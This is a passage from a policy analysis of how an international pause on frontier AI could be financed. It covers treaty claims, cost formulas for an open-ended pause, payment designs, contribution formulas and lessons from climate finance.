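A company's treaty rights would also depend on its home country. The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea allows investors to bring claims against the host government, so Samsung could bring one over its chip factory in Texas. Taiwan has no such treaty with the United States, so TSMC could bring a claim over its Arizona factories only if it owned them through a company in a country that does. An American cloud company would have no treaty claim against its own government.

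A pause treaty could deal with many of these claims in advance. Its members could agree that measures the pause requires do not breach the investment treaties between them, and withdraw their consent to arbitration over such measures. The agreement would not bind states outside the pause, so investors from those states would keep their treaty rights. Companies from member states might also try to use those rights by holding their data centres through a subsidiary in a non-member country.

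The fund could close this gap by paying owners only after they and their parent companies had waived all claims. The lignite contract contains such a waiver, covering claims in both national courts and international tribunals. LEAG's owners, EPH and PPF, argued that the operators could otherwise have obtained compensation under the Energy Charter Treaty. The German government considered that the clause merely restated existing law for EU investors, because the European Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that they could not take member states to arbitration under treaties between those states. The clause also covered investors from outside the EU.

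The Green members asked whether this clause had raised the price of the deal, and the government did not answer directly. It later told the Commission that the waiver's value was hard to quantify. An AI fund would probably pay least for waivers before the pause began, while owners were still unsure how much they would lose and whether a tribunal would side with them. Vattenfall negotiated its settlement after it had won in the Constitutional Court and while a multibillion-euro arbitration was still pending.

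## Costing a pause that has no end date

Based on company accounts, exporters would lose roughly $75 billion to $219 billion in the first year of a pause that also capped chip production. A fund's total cost would depend on how many years it paid compensation, and neither published proposal sets that number.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) dates Plan A's deal between the United States and China to 2029, the start of the full pause to 2035 and the restart to 2040. These dates come from a scenario, and a real treaty might not keep to them. The planners also describe an alternative, Plan S, which *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, summarises as a nearly complete pause of unspecified length. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the planners calls Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

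The pause in the MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have been solving safety problems successfully for several years and agree that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored AI project.

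Members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council could amend the agreement, and only by consensus. As long as the Council consists of the United States and China, either country could keep the halt going, and no exporter could end it. An exporter could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its advanced chip-making equipment.

### Deciding that a pause is over

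Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for better models in arms-control and environmental treaties. None of the treaties surveyed includes criteria for when it should end. Their provisions mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke recommends that limits on training last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for safely resuming development. If members had not agreed on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw on four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

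Finke expects members to raise the training limit in steps. Each step would probably restore some of the exporters' business, so a fund would need to re-estimate their losses each time.

People would also try to manipulate any condition for ending the pause. AI companies would try to meet it whether or not the danger had passed, and other groups might work to keep the pause in place after development had become safe. If the condition were an absence of AI accidents, someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause one. Finke does not discuss compensation, but a state that received more from a fund than it lost would also have a reason to prolong the pause.

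### A total that may not exist

Suppose a fund promises to cover a loss for as long as the pause lasts. The loss starts at L a year and grows at rate g. The fund discounts later payments at rate r, and the pause has a chance h of ending in any given year, if it has lasted until then. The expected cost in today's money is about:

L ÷ (r + h − g)

Without h, this is the standard formula for a payment that grows forever. In *Growth Perpetuities*, a textbook chapter, a payment that starts at $105 next year, grows at 5% and is discounted at 10% is worth $105 ÷ 0.05, or $2,100. Adding h has the same effect as raising the discount rate, because later payments are less likely to fall due.

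Suppose a loss starts at $100 billion a year and grows by 10% annually, with a discount rate of 4%. If the pause has a 20% chance of ending each year, the expected total, discounted to today, is $100 billion ÷ (0.04 + 0.20 − 0.10), or about $714 billion. If the chance is only 5%, the denominator is −0.01 and there is no finite total.

In the 5% case, the loss grows by 10% a year, while discounting and the chance that the pause has ended reduce it by only about 9%. Each year therefore adds about 1% more to the expected cost than the year before. The expected cost is $2.2 trillion over the first 20 years and $4.9 trillion over the first 40, and it never levels off. The pause has about an 8% chance of lasting more than 50 years, by which time the loss would exceed $11 trillion a year.

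A fixed end date removes this problem, even if the pause lasts just as long on average:

| Length of pause | Fixed end date | No end date, same average length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $583 billion | $714 billion |
| 20 years | $3.9 trillion | No finite total |

On the same assumptions, the two-year extension that Finke allows would add about $290 billion to the cost of a five-year pause.

Losses could not grow faster than the discount rate forever. If, in the 5% case, they grew at 10% for 20 years and at 2% after that, the total would be about $4 trillion. If the fast growth lasted 40 years, it would be about $7 trillion. The total therefore depends on economic growth in the 2050s and 2060s, which donors would be arguing about before they had paid for the first year.

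The discount rate matters just as much. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), an investor's model of a two-year pause, predicts interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without AI regulation. If the pause has a 5% chance of ending, the total is $5 trillion at the 7% rate and $1.7 trillion at 11%. The lower rate seems the better choice, since donors would be borrowing during a pause.

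### How likely a pause is to end

Past moratoria don't give a reliable value for h. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* contrasts brief moratoria with others that governments may never lift. The scientists' moratorium on recombinant DNA in 1974 and the 2014 moratorium on research that makes pathogens more dangerous were both brief. The moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests began in 1958 and later became a treaty, and many countries still ban human cloning. No country lost an industry the size of Taiwan's chip exports because of these measures, so the pressure to end an AI pause would probably be stronger.

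A fund that can't tell which kind of pause it is paying for should not average the two values of h. Suppose h is equally likely to be 20% or 5%. Using the average, 12.5%, gives a total cost of $1.5 trillion. But the expected cost is infinite if h is 5%, and a 50% chance of that makes the overall expected cost infinite too. The longer the pause lasted, the more likely it would be that h was 5%.

In Gan's model, by contrast, a pause becomes harder to sustain over time. Compute keeps growing while training is paused, so a country that secretly resumed could catch up with the leader sooner. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. The other side would have less time to respond, and both would need to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's main example, cooperation becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs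 half as much, whereas Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months.

These numbers are illustrative, and the model allows compute to double every six months, which a cap on chip production would prevent. A strict pause might therefore last longer than a mild one and cost more per year. If h did rise over time, the fund's expected bill would fall only because the pause was likely to collapse.

### Losses that fade and losses that compound

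The formula gives a much steadier answer for data centres. Their owners can claim only for income that existing chips would have earned, which would have fallen anyway as the chips aged. At a fall of 20% a year, g is −20%. A first-year loss of $100 billion then comes to $227 billion if the pause has a 20% chance of ending each year, $345 billion if the chance is 5%, and $417 billion if the pause never ends.

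Even that may be too high under the MIRI draft, because its limits on new chips could keep old ones earning money after their owners would otherwise have scrapped them. A fund should deduct that extra income.

Lost growth can continue after the pause ends. In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, a two-year pause causes AI companies to forgo $604 billion of revenue in 2028 and $1.2 trillion in 2029. The revenue gap keeps widening after the pause and reaches about $175 trillion in 2040. The present value of the forgone revenue is about $112 trillion, and the pause years account for less than 2% of it.

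Nearly all of the loss in the model comes after the pause, partly because the model assumes regulation will then hold AI progress to half its unrestricted rate. It also assumes that AI revenue would reach $200 trillion in 2040 without a pause, which is more than the world's present output, so the total loss is best read as an illustration. A fund would still have to decide whether to cover losses after the pause. If it didn't, recipients would bear nearly all of the modeled loss, but if it did, donors would be paying for slower growth long after training had resumed.

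Because the pause has no end date, no treasury could budget for a promise to replace all forgone growth, and no recipient should believe one. A fund could instead promise a fixed sum, payments for a fixed number of years, or a fixed share of a measured loss.

Exporters' claims could grow or shrink, depending on what the fund covers. If it pays for lost orders, the claim grows with the AI market that would have existed. If it pays for idle factories, the claim shrinks as the machines age and the owners find other uses for them.

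### Four ways to pay

Suppose an exporter loses $10 billion a year and everyone expects the pause to last five years. The fund could pay $50 billion at the start, or it could pay yearly and stop when the pause ends. The yearly payments could start at $10 billion and fall by $2 billion each year, stay at $10 billion in three-year terms that donors may renew, or start at $10 billion and rise or fall with an index of chip demand.

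| Total in $ billion, ignoring interest | Pause lasts 2 years | 5 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter's loss | 20 | 50 | 150 |
| Lump sum | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tapering payments | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| Three-year terms, always renewed | 20 | 50 | 150 |
| Three-year terms, renewed once | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Indexed, index rises 10% a year | 21 | 61 | 318 |
| Indexed, index falls 10% a year | 19 | 41 | 79 |

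With a **lump sum**, donors know from the start what they will pay. They overpay if the pause ends early, and the exporter bears the whole extra loss if it runs long. The exporter has no interest in prolonging the pause, since it keeps the money however long the pause lasts and regains its customers when training resumes. It may also be tempted to leave the agreement once it has been paid. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would control the length of the pause, but exporters paid a lump sum would bear the risk of a long one. A lump sum suits data centres better, because their losses vary much less with the length of the pause.

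**Tapering payments** are designed for an exporter that can gradually move its factories and workers to other products. If it can't, it bears a growing share of the loss and has good reason to want the pause to end. Donors save money if the pause ends early. The exporter gains from a longer pause only while the payments last, and only if it adapts faster than they fall. A five-year taper would fit Finke's five-year agreement fairly well, but if a halt lasted decades, the payments could end while the exporter still bore much of its loss.

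Renewing payments every three years resembles the Multilateral Fund's cycle and divides the risk of a long pause between donors and the exporter. Donors cover the exporter's losses while they keep renewing, and the exporter bears them if donors stop. If the pause ends early, payments stop along with the losses. An exporter that receives exactly what it loses has no financial reason to prolong the pause, but one that has found other customers since the last estimate does, because its payments now exceed its losses. Finke warns that a fixed expiry date gives interest groups an occasion to influence the decision on renewal, and a renewal date for payments would do the same.

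Such decisions can come late. The United States and Russia extended New START, their 2010 nuclear arms treaty, only days before it was due to expire in 2021. Neither country depended on the other for income under that treaty, but a chip maker deciding whether to keep an idle factory would need to know much sooner. The MIRI draft would also weaken an exporter's position in these talks, because its threat to leave over missed payments would not be very convincing if leaving meant surrendering its machines.

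An AI fund could reduce this problem by agreeing on each term's funding at least a year before the previous term ends. It should not do this at the three-year review conference, where a dispute over the budget could turn into one over the pause itself.

**Indexed payments** protect the exporter if the market it gave up would have boomed. Donors bear the cost of both a boom and a long pause. A suitable index is hard to find. The pause itself would depress demand for AI chips, and an index of other chips could differ widely from the exporter's loss, as the last two rows of the table show. If payments rise above the loss, the exporter gains from every extra year of the pause. A large chip maker might also be able to influence the index through its own prices.

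*The Risk-free Rate and the Risk-adjusted Growth Rate*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses French government bonds that were once indexed to national growth to find that the risk-adjusted growth rate exceeded the risk-free interest rate. This implies that a permanent claim on the whole economy's growth would have no finite value. A compensation fund with payments indexed to growth would therefore need a ceiling on those payments or a final payment date.

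Guaranteeing compensation in three-year terms would give donors a figure they could budget for. If the loss starts at $100 billion a year and grows by 10% annually, the first term would cost them about $330 billion, even when an open-ended promise has no finite total. The exporter would bear the risk of losses after the guarantee ends.

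## Who would pay, and by what formula

Donors would need a formula, called a burden-sharing rule, to split the $330 billion cost of a three-year guarantee among states or firms. The United States has the most at stake in the choice of rule. Its share of the first year's $100 billion would be $22 billion on the UN's scale, but $72 billion if countries paid according to how much AI compute they host.

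### Ability, responsibility and benefit

International organisations usually charge members according to their ability to pay. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), which covers 2025 to 2027, starts from each country's national income, averaged over three and six years. Countries with heavy debts or below-average income per person get a discount, and the others make up the difference. No country pays more than 22% of the total, a ceiling that only the United States reaches, and none pays less than 0.001%.

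The UN applies this scale to a regular budget of less than $4 billion a year, so the minimum rate costs Tuvalu less than $40,000. In a $100 billion fund, the same rate would cost Tuvalu $1 million, or about $100 per inhabitant, while the United States would pay about $65 per inhabitant. A pause fund would therefore have to drop the minimum. Charging each country according to its share of world income would avoid the problem, but poor countries would lose their discount and the United States would lose the ceiling on its share.

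The UN charges the five permanent members of the Security Council a premium for peacekeeping because they have special powers and responsibilities. Its 2025 rates are 26.2% of the peacekeeping budget for the United States and 23.8% for China. A pause fund could charge a similar premium. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China alone would decide when the halt ends, which is a good reason to charge them more. At the peacekeeping rates, they would together pay half of the fund.

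Another principle is that whoever creates a danger should pay to reduce it. A fund could measure responsibility by each country's share of frontier training, but the United States and China do nearly all of that, so they would pay nearly everything. AI compute is only slightly more spread out. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of it has ended up in the United States and 10% in China.

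States could also pay in proportion to the benefit they expect, meaning the value they place on a lower risk of catastrophe. Nobody can observe that value, and a government that wanted a smaller bill would understate it. But if the pause reduces everyone's chance of dying by the same amount, and each government values a life in proportion to its country's income per person, then each country's total benefit is proportional to its income per person times its population, which is its national income. The benefit rule would then produce the same bills as income shares.

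The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how worried a government would have to be about AI to justify paying. The US Department of Transportation has valued preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, cutting each American's yearly risk of death by one in 200,000 is worth about $22 billion, as much as the United States would owe on the UN scale. A government with even slight fears about AI could justify that contribution, although it would also have to count its own industry's losses.

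### Dividing $100 billion

The table divides one year's fund in three ways. The Gulf states are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

| Yearly bill, $ billion | UN scale | World income | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0 | 26 | 72 |
| China | 20.0 | 17 | 10 |
| European Union | 22.2 | 18 | 4 |
| Japan | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Gulf states | 2.4 | 2 | 2 |
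| Everyone else | 26.4 | 33.5 | 10 |

The income shares for the United States (25.6% of world output) and Japan (3.5%) come from *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), and the others are rounded estimates based on IMF data. The EU's 4% share of compute comes from the clusters tracked in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). The compute shares for Japan and the Gulf are guesses.

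Japan would pay about twice as much on the UN scale as on current income shares, because the UN uses income figures from years when the yen was stronger. Japan also helps make up for the discounts given to poorer countries and the cap on the American share.

A pause would need both the United States and China, and they would want opposite formulas. Basing contributions on compute instead of the UN scale would save China $10 billion a year and cost the United States another $50 billion. Under an average of the two formulas, the United States would pay $47 billion a year and China $15 billion, which Washington would probably still reject.

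China's compute share also depends on how the fund measures it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the share at about 11.5% of the world's AI compute by power consumption but only about 5% by chip performance, because China's chips need more electricity for the same work. China has 17.6% of the capacity in the clusters the Federal Reserve tracks, though these cover only 10 to 20% of world capacity. China's bill could therefore range from $5 billion to almost $18 billion. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

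A fund would also have to charge either the country where the chips are located or the country whose companies own them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is outside the United States. The United Arab Emirates is planning 5 gigawatts of data centres, many with American partners, and would much prefer a rule based on ownership. Neither rule reliably charges the developer that uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes.

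Compute shares can also change faster than income shares. In the Federal Reserve's data, the United States had 83% of tracked capacity outside China in July 2025. If companies built every cluster that was then planned for 2030, the US share would fall to 54%. A fund could prevent arguments about unbuilt data centres by using each country's share as of a date before the talks began.

A compute rule would still create a conflict between billing and monitoring. Inspectors need states to declare their chips, but every declared chip would raise a state's bill. Neither income rule has this drawback.

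### What the payers could claim back

The net cost to each country depends on which countries' losses the fund accepts. If the pause includes a production cap, annual losses at the midpoints of the earlier estimates would be about $56 billion for Taiwan, $62 billion for South Korea, and $15 billion each for the Netherlands and Japan, assuming an even split of their joint figure. A fund that paid only these four would face claims of just under $150 billion a year and could cover about two-thirds of them.

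A broad fund would also accept claims from American companies and from data-centre owners everywhere. Excluding Taiwan's chips and all memory, spending on AI equipment is about $480 billion a year. If American chip designers receive half of that, lose 80% of those sales and earn 60 cents less for each dollar of lost sales, their income falls by $115 billion a year. A 15% fall in the value of American data centres, spread over five years, adds $30 billion. Chinese and Gulf data centres might add $8 billion. All claims together would total about $300 billion, so the fund could cover only a third of each.

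The next table shows each country's bill minus these payments, in billions of dollars a year. A minus sign means the country receives more than it pays.

| | UN scale, narrow fund | UN scale, broad fund | Compute, narrow fund | Compute, broad fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | −26 | 72 | 24 |
| China | 20 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| European Union | 12 | 17 | −6 | −1 |
| Japan | −3 | 2 | −8 | −3 |
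| Gulf states | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under a broad fund that used the UN scale for contributions, the United States would pay in $22 billion and take out $48 billion. China would pay a net $18 billion a year into a fund whose largest beneficiaries were Nvidia and other American companies, and would be very unlikely to agree to that. China could also respond with larger claims, because the example leaves out its exports of AI-related goods. The insurer Allianz Trade puts China's share of world exports of these goods at 18%, ahead of Taiwan's 12%, according to The Asset.

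Charging by compute would make the United States a net payer again, but at least $57 billion of the $100 billion would go back to the country it came from. Much of that taxpayer money would go to shareholders.

This circular flow would also undermine the fund's main purpose by shrinking the payments most likely to determine whether an exporter joins. Taiwan would get about $38 billion a year from the narrow fund but $19 billion from the broad one, and South Korea's payment would also fall by half. The fund would work better if it paid only across borders and left each government to decide whether to compensate its own companies.

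The United States might accept this and then ask for a lower contribution because of its own losses. This would be the same claim in another form, since for every $10 billion taken off the American bill, other contributors would have to pay more or the exporters would receive less. The EU would face a smaller version of the problem. On the UN scale, the Netherlands would pay $1.3 billion and receive $10 billion from the narrow fund, while Germany would pay $5.7 billion and receive nothing.

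### Charging the industry

Companies could pay instead of governments, as they do for oil spills. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which date from a 1971 convention, compensate people harmed by tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year contributes in proportion to the amount it receives. Governments report the tonnages, but the companies pay the fund directly, so legislatures don't have to approve the money each year. Levies are small in quiet years and rise after a large spill.

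An AI fund could use a register of chips instead of the tonnage reports. Collection would be easy because a few large companies own most of the chips. Those companies would object to paying so much of the total, and the oil funds have faced a similar complaint. Japanese companies received so much oil that governments temporarily capped any one country's share of contributions to the 1992 fund at 27.5%.

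Oil companies also had much less to pay. The 1992 fund limits compensation to 203 million special drawing rights per spill (somewhat under $300 million), including the shipowner's part. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, expected losses so far exceeded the limit then in force that the fund at first paid only 15% of each claim. The United States never joined and finances its own fund with a tax on oil.

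Oil also keeps arriving after a spill, so the levy keeps raising money, but a pause would reduce some of the activities that an AI fund might tax. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost $1 trillion is going into data centres worldwide in 2026, about $670 billion of it from the largest American technology companies. A 10% levy on the worldwide total would raise nearly $100 billion today. If a production cap cut that spending by 70 to 90%, the rate would have to be between 33 and 100% to raise the same amount.

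AI revenue would hold up better, at least at first, because customers could keep using existing models. Later revenue would depend on the training limit. The MIRI draft sets its limit well below today's best models, so no new rival could train a model to match them, and their owners might be able to keep prices high. If the limit were set at the level of today's best models, competitors would catch up and prices would probably fall.

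A levy on AI developers' revenue would raise too little to cover the fund. A 10% levy on Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year would bring in less than $7 billion. If all other developers together earned twice as much as Anthropic, the levy would raise about $20 billion, a fifth of the $100 billion fund. If revenue then fell by 10% a year while exporters' claims grew by 10% a year, after five years the levy would bring in $12 billion a year against claims of $161 billion. Nearly all the levy would come from American companies, since Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Foreign customers would bear part of the cost through higher prices.

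A levy on installed chips looks more promising. If the world has the equivalent of 60 million H100s at the end of 2026, charging about $1,700 a year for each would raise $100 billion. That is 19 cents an hour for a chip that cost about $31,000 in 2025. Under a production cap, the number of chips would stay fairly steady, and the levy would take back some of the extra income owners earned from scarcity.

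If the pause only capped training, new chips would keep arriving and rents could fall, so the same charge would add to owners' losses. Because American companies own most chips, the levy would cost them about as much as the compute formula would cost the American treasury. A state that hid 100,000 H100s would also save about $170 million a year in levy payments, although that is probably minor compared with the other reasons for hiding them.

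### Profits that a pause would prevent

The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits is *The Windfall Clause* (2020) by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In the paper's example schedule, a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%.

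World output is now about $120 trillion, so the obligation would start at $120 billion of yearly profit. A company that made $500 billion would owe only $3.8 billion. It would have to make about $1.65 trillion in a year to owe $100 billion. The clause depends on some company making very large profits from advanced AI, which a strict pause would prevent for as long as it lasted.

Governments could require AI companies to promise a share of any future windfall as a condition of resuming training after a pause. Such a promise costs little while every company thinks its own chance of a windfall is small, and it would be much harder to obtain from a company that had already earned one.

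A fund could try to borrow against those later profits. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes how the vaccine alliance Gavi does something similar. Donor countries make legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, the World Bank turns the pledges into bonds, and Gavi gets the proceeds immediately. Investors would charge far more to lend against AI profits that depend on an unknown restart date. The fund and its bondholders would also have a financial interest in ending the pause early. Government pledges would avoid that, but taxpayers would then pay.

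### The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI

The same UN report, which Secretary-General António Guterres presented to the General Assembly in July 2025, proposes a voluntary Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. This suggests how much diplomats have thought they could raise for AI. Guterres called for the fund again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with a target of $3 billion (UN Geneva, 2026). That is 3% of what a fund paying out $100 billion a year would need annually.

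The Global Fund would help countries that have almost no AI capacity acquire basic skills, data, computing power and a national strategy over two to four years. It would support them in adopting AI rather than pay them to give anything up. Because they would receive this help whether or not a pause happened, the fund could not also reward them for joining one unless the UN changed its terms.

Most of the core funding would come from governments and philanthropies. The report also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. At the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions, and raising $100 billion would take $200 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year.

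One model for such a donation is the charge on airline tickets that helps finance Unitaid, a global health organisation. The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or a little over $100 million a year. That is close to what the ozone fund's donors have just promised, and it might pay for chip registers and inspectors in poorer countries. Replacing Taiwan's or South Korea's lost orders would require compulsory contributions on a scale the UN report does not consider.

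### China, sceptics and AI companies

On the UN scale, China would owe $20 billion a year unless a pause fund classed it as a developing country. The Multilateral Fund does, so China receives grants and owes nothing. If a pause fund did the same, every other country's bill would rise by 25%. If the United States also kept its 22% ceiling, the increase for the remaining countries would be 34%, and the EU's bill would reach about $30 billion.

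China has a reasonable argument for paying less than the United States. Its income per person is about a sixth of the American level, and it has about 5% of the world's AI compute, measured by chip performance, partly because of American export controls. But China now pays a larger share of the UN budget than its share of world income. The Japan Times (2024) reported that China's assessment had risen by 4.75 percentage points, taking it past 20% for the first time. In 2025 China said it would stop seeking the special treatment that developing countries can claim in new World Trade Organization negotiations, though it kept its developing-country status. And a government with a veto over the end of the pause could hardly expect others to finance the pause alone. The peacekeeping scale might be an easier basis for a deal, because China already pays a premium as a great power under that scale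 without giving up its claim to be a developing country.

Sceptical governments are harder to charge because they see little benefit in a pause. If a pause can't work without such a government, billing it is pointless, because a state that needs $30 billion to join will ask for $40 billion if it is also billed $10 billion. If a pause can work without it, a formula based on income at least prevents it from reducing its bill by claiming to be sceptical, though it could decline to join.

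The UN's experience shows that a formal duty to pay may achieve little. In the early 1960s, France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping missions they opposed. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the General Assembly could divide the costs among all members because they were expenses of the organisation. The two countries still didn't pay, and the Assembly chose not to take away their votes. *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget* (Global Issues, 2025) calls the United States both the UN's largest contributor and its largest defaulter.

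The argument against paying AI companies is strongest for frontier developers. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so they would find it hard to argue later that a pause was unforeseeable. The 1992 oil convention lets its fund refuse claimants who caused the damage deliberately or through negligence, and a pause fund could have a similar rule for companies whose own training created the danger.

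The ozone fund was less strict and paid chemical makers to close their plants. Its donors were paying to end production, which would protect the ozone layer whether or not the owners deserved the money. The same reasoning favours paying TSMC, even though it too profited from the AI race, because Taiwan's cooperation matters more to a pause than withholding money from the company.

Frontier developers have less to offer in return, since most are in the United States and China, which could order them to stop. Their engineers have more to offer, because they could leave. The funded research placements in the MIRI draft have a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, the EU, Japan and Russia set up in the 1990s to fund civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists. A pause fund could pay for such placements without paying the shareholders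 of the engineers' former employers.

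## Whether promised money arrives: the record of climate finance

A formula would set what each donor owed a pause fund, but it would not make the donor pay. Climate finance is the closest test of whether governments deliver sums this large. Rich countries promised developing countries $100 billion a year by 2020, and later promised $300 billion a year by 2035.

### The $100 billion goal

Developed countries made the first promise at the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009. They said they would "mobilise" the money to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate, and they later extended the goal to 2025. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps the main count. *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024) gives its figures for 2020 to 2022, and *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) gives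 the later ones.

| Year | Total, $ billion | Of which private |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 83.3 | 13.1 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | 14.4 |
| 2022 | 115.9 | 21.9 |
| 2023 | 132.8 | 22.9 |
| 2024 | 136.7 | 30.5 |

By this count, donors reached the goal two years late, after falling short by a combined $27 billion in 2020 and 2021. That is a fairly good record for a promise made eleven years in advance. Most of the dispute is about what donors were allowed to count toward the goal.

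"Mobilise" covers grants, loans, and private investment that public money helped to attract. In 2022, loans made up 69% of the public money and grants only 28%, or $25.6 billion. The OECD counts loans at face value even though borrowers must repay them. If a government lends $100 million for ten years at 1% interest when the market rate is 5%, the borrower saves $4 million a year, which is worth about $31 million today. The official total still rises by $100 million, as it would if the loan carried the market rate and cost the lender nothing.

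The charity Oxfam recalculates the total by counting each loan at the value of its subsidy and marking down projects that have little to do with climate. Oxfam (2025) put the true value for 2022 at $28 billion to $35 billion. In *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion*, it estimates $33 billion to $45 billion for 2024, at most a third of the official figure.

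Governments never agreed on a definition, so neither count is simply wrong. A loan can be very useful for building a wind farm, which earns the money to repay it. But a loan would not compensate South Korea for lost memory chip sales, because the country would have to repay it. Oxfam's method is therefore the better guide for a fund that replaces lost income.

Donors had also promised at Copenhagen that the money would be "new and additional", again without agreeing on a baseline. Much of the public money comes from foreign-aid budgets, so a donor could count a project it would have paid for anyway, or cut a health programme to fund a climate one. Donors to a pause fund might similarly count chips they would have bought from Taiwan anyway. The fund could prevent this by crediting only cash paid into its own account.

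### The $300 billion goal after COP31

In 2024 governments agreed on a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources. Thwaites (2026) notes in *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* that the latest total is far below both figures. The new goal is easier to meet than it looks, because countries may count all climate lending by multilateral development banks. Under the old goal, the OECD counted only the share it attributed to developed countries.

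Even without that change, climate finance would need to grow only about 7% a year to reach $300 billion from its 2024 level, compared with 11% a year since 2016. But Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that developed countries have pledged to spend a total of $11.7 billion a year directly over the next few years, down from around $40 billion. Most of the old pledges expired in 2025. Only five countries have replaced theirs, and the United Kingdom is the only major donor among them. The United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts, and many European governments have cut their aid budgets. Germany also missed its €6 billion commitment for 2025, according to Eckstein (2026), in *Multilateral climate funds*.

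Gabbatiss also reports that direct public spending in 2024 was broadly in line with what donors had pledged, though some missed their targets and others exceeded them. As a group, donors largely kept their specific pledges until those expired, and the problems began when they had to make new ones. An exporter paid in three-year terms would face the same risk at each renewal.

COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement and did little to fill the gap. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance and the failure to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation. EESI's *COP31 Dispatch* (2026) names fossil fuels and finance as the main causes of the deadlock. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026)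 blames the EU's insistence on fossil-fuel language and says many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance.

The $300 billion goal still stands, but the first official check on progress is not due until 2028.

### Two funds that depend on pledges

The Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects such as flood defences in developing countries, has a target of at least $300 million a year. At COP31 it raised $50.2 million, more than half of it from Spain. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations* lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Canada and Australia among the countries that pledged nothing. The total had not changed by 2 December, according to Business & Financial Times' *Adaptation Fund secures just US$50.2m against US$300m target at COP31* (2026). The fund had also missed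 its target in each of the three previous years.

The Adaptation Fund has one source of money that no parliament has to approve each year. A 2% share of the proceeds from carbon trading under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, has raised $222 million, compared with $1.9 billion in pledges from governments (Thwaites's *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker*, updated in November 2026). COP31 cleared the way for a mandatory 5% share under the Paris Agreement's carbon market (Power Shift Africa's *COP31 resolves the Transition of the Adaptation Fund*). The revenue will depend on how many credits the market issues and what they sell for.

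The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage helps countries recover from harm that climate change has already done. Donors pledged $661 million when governments launched it at the end of 2023, but only about $144 million more over the next two years. By March 2026, donors had paid in $446 million of the $817 million pledged, or 55% (Climate Funds Update, 2026). According to an earlier count in *Wealthy nations accused of delaying loss and damage fund with slow payments*, Italy, the EU and Luxembourg had not said when they would pay, while others, including Australia and Sweden, were paying in instalments.

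The fund opened its first call for projects, worth $250 million, in November 2025. AFP's *Cash only* (2025) reported that the first grants were due from mid-2026, but by April 2026 Climate Funds Update expected them only late that year, about three years after the fund's launch.

### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

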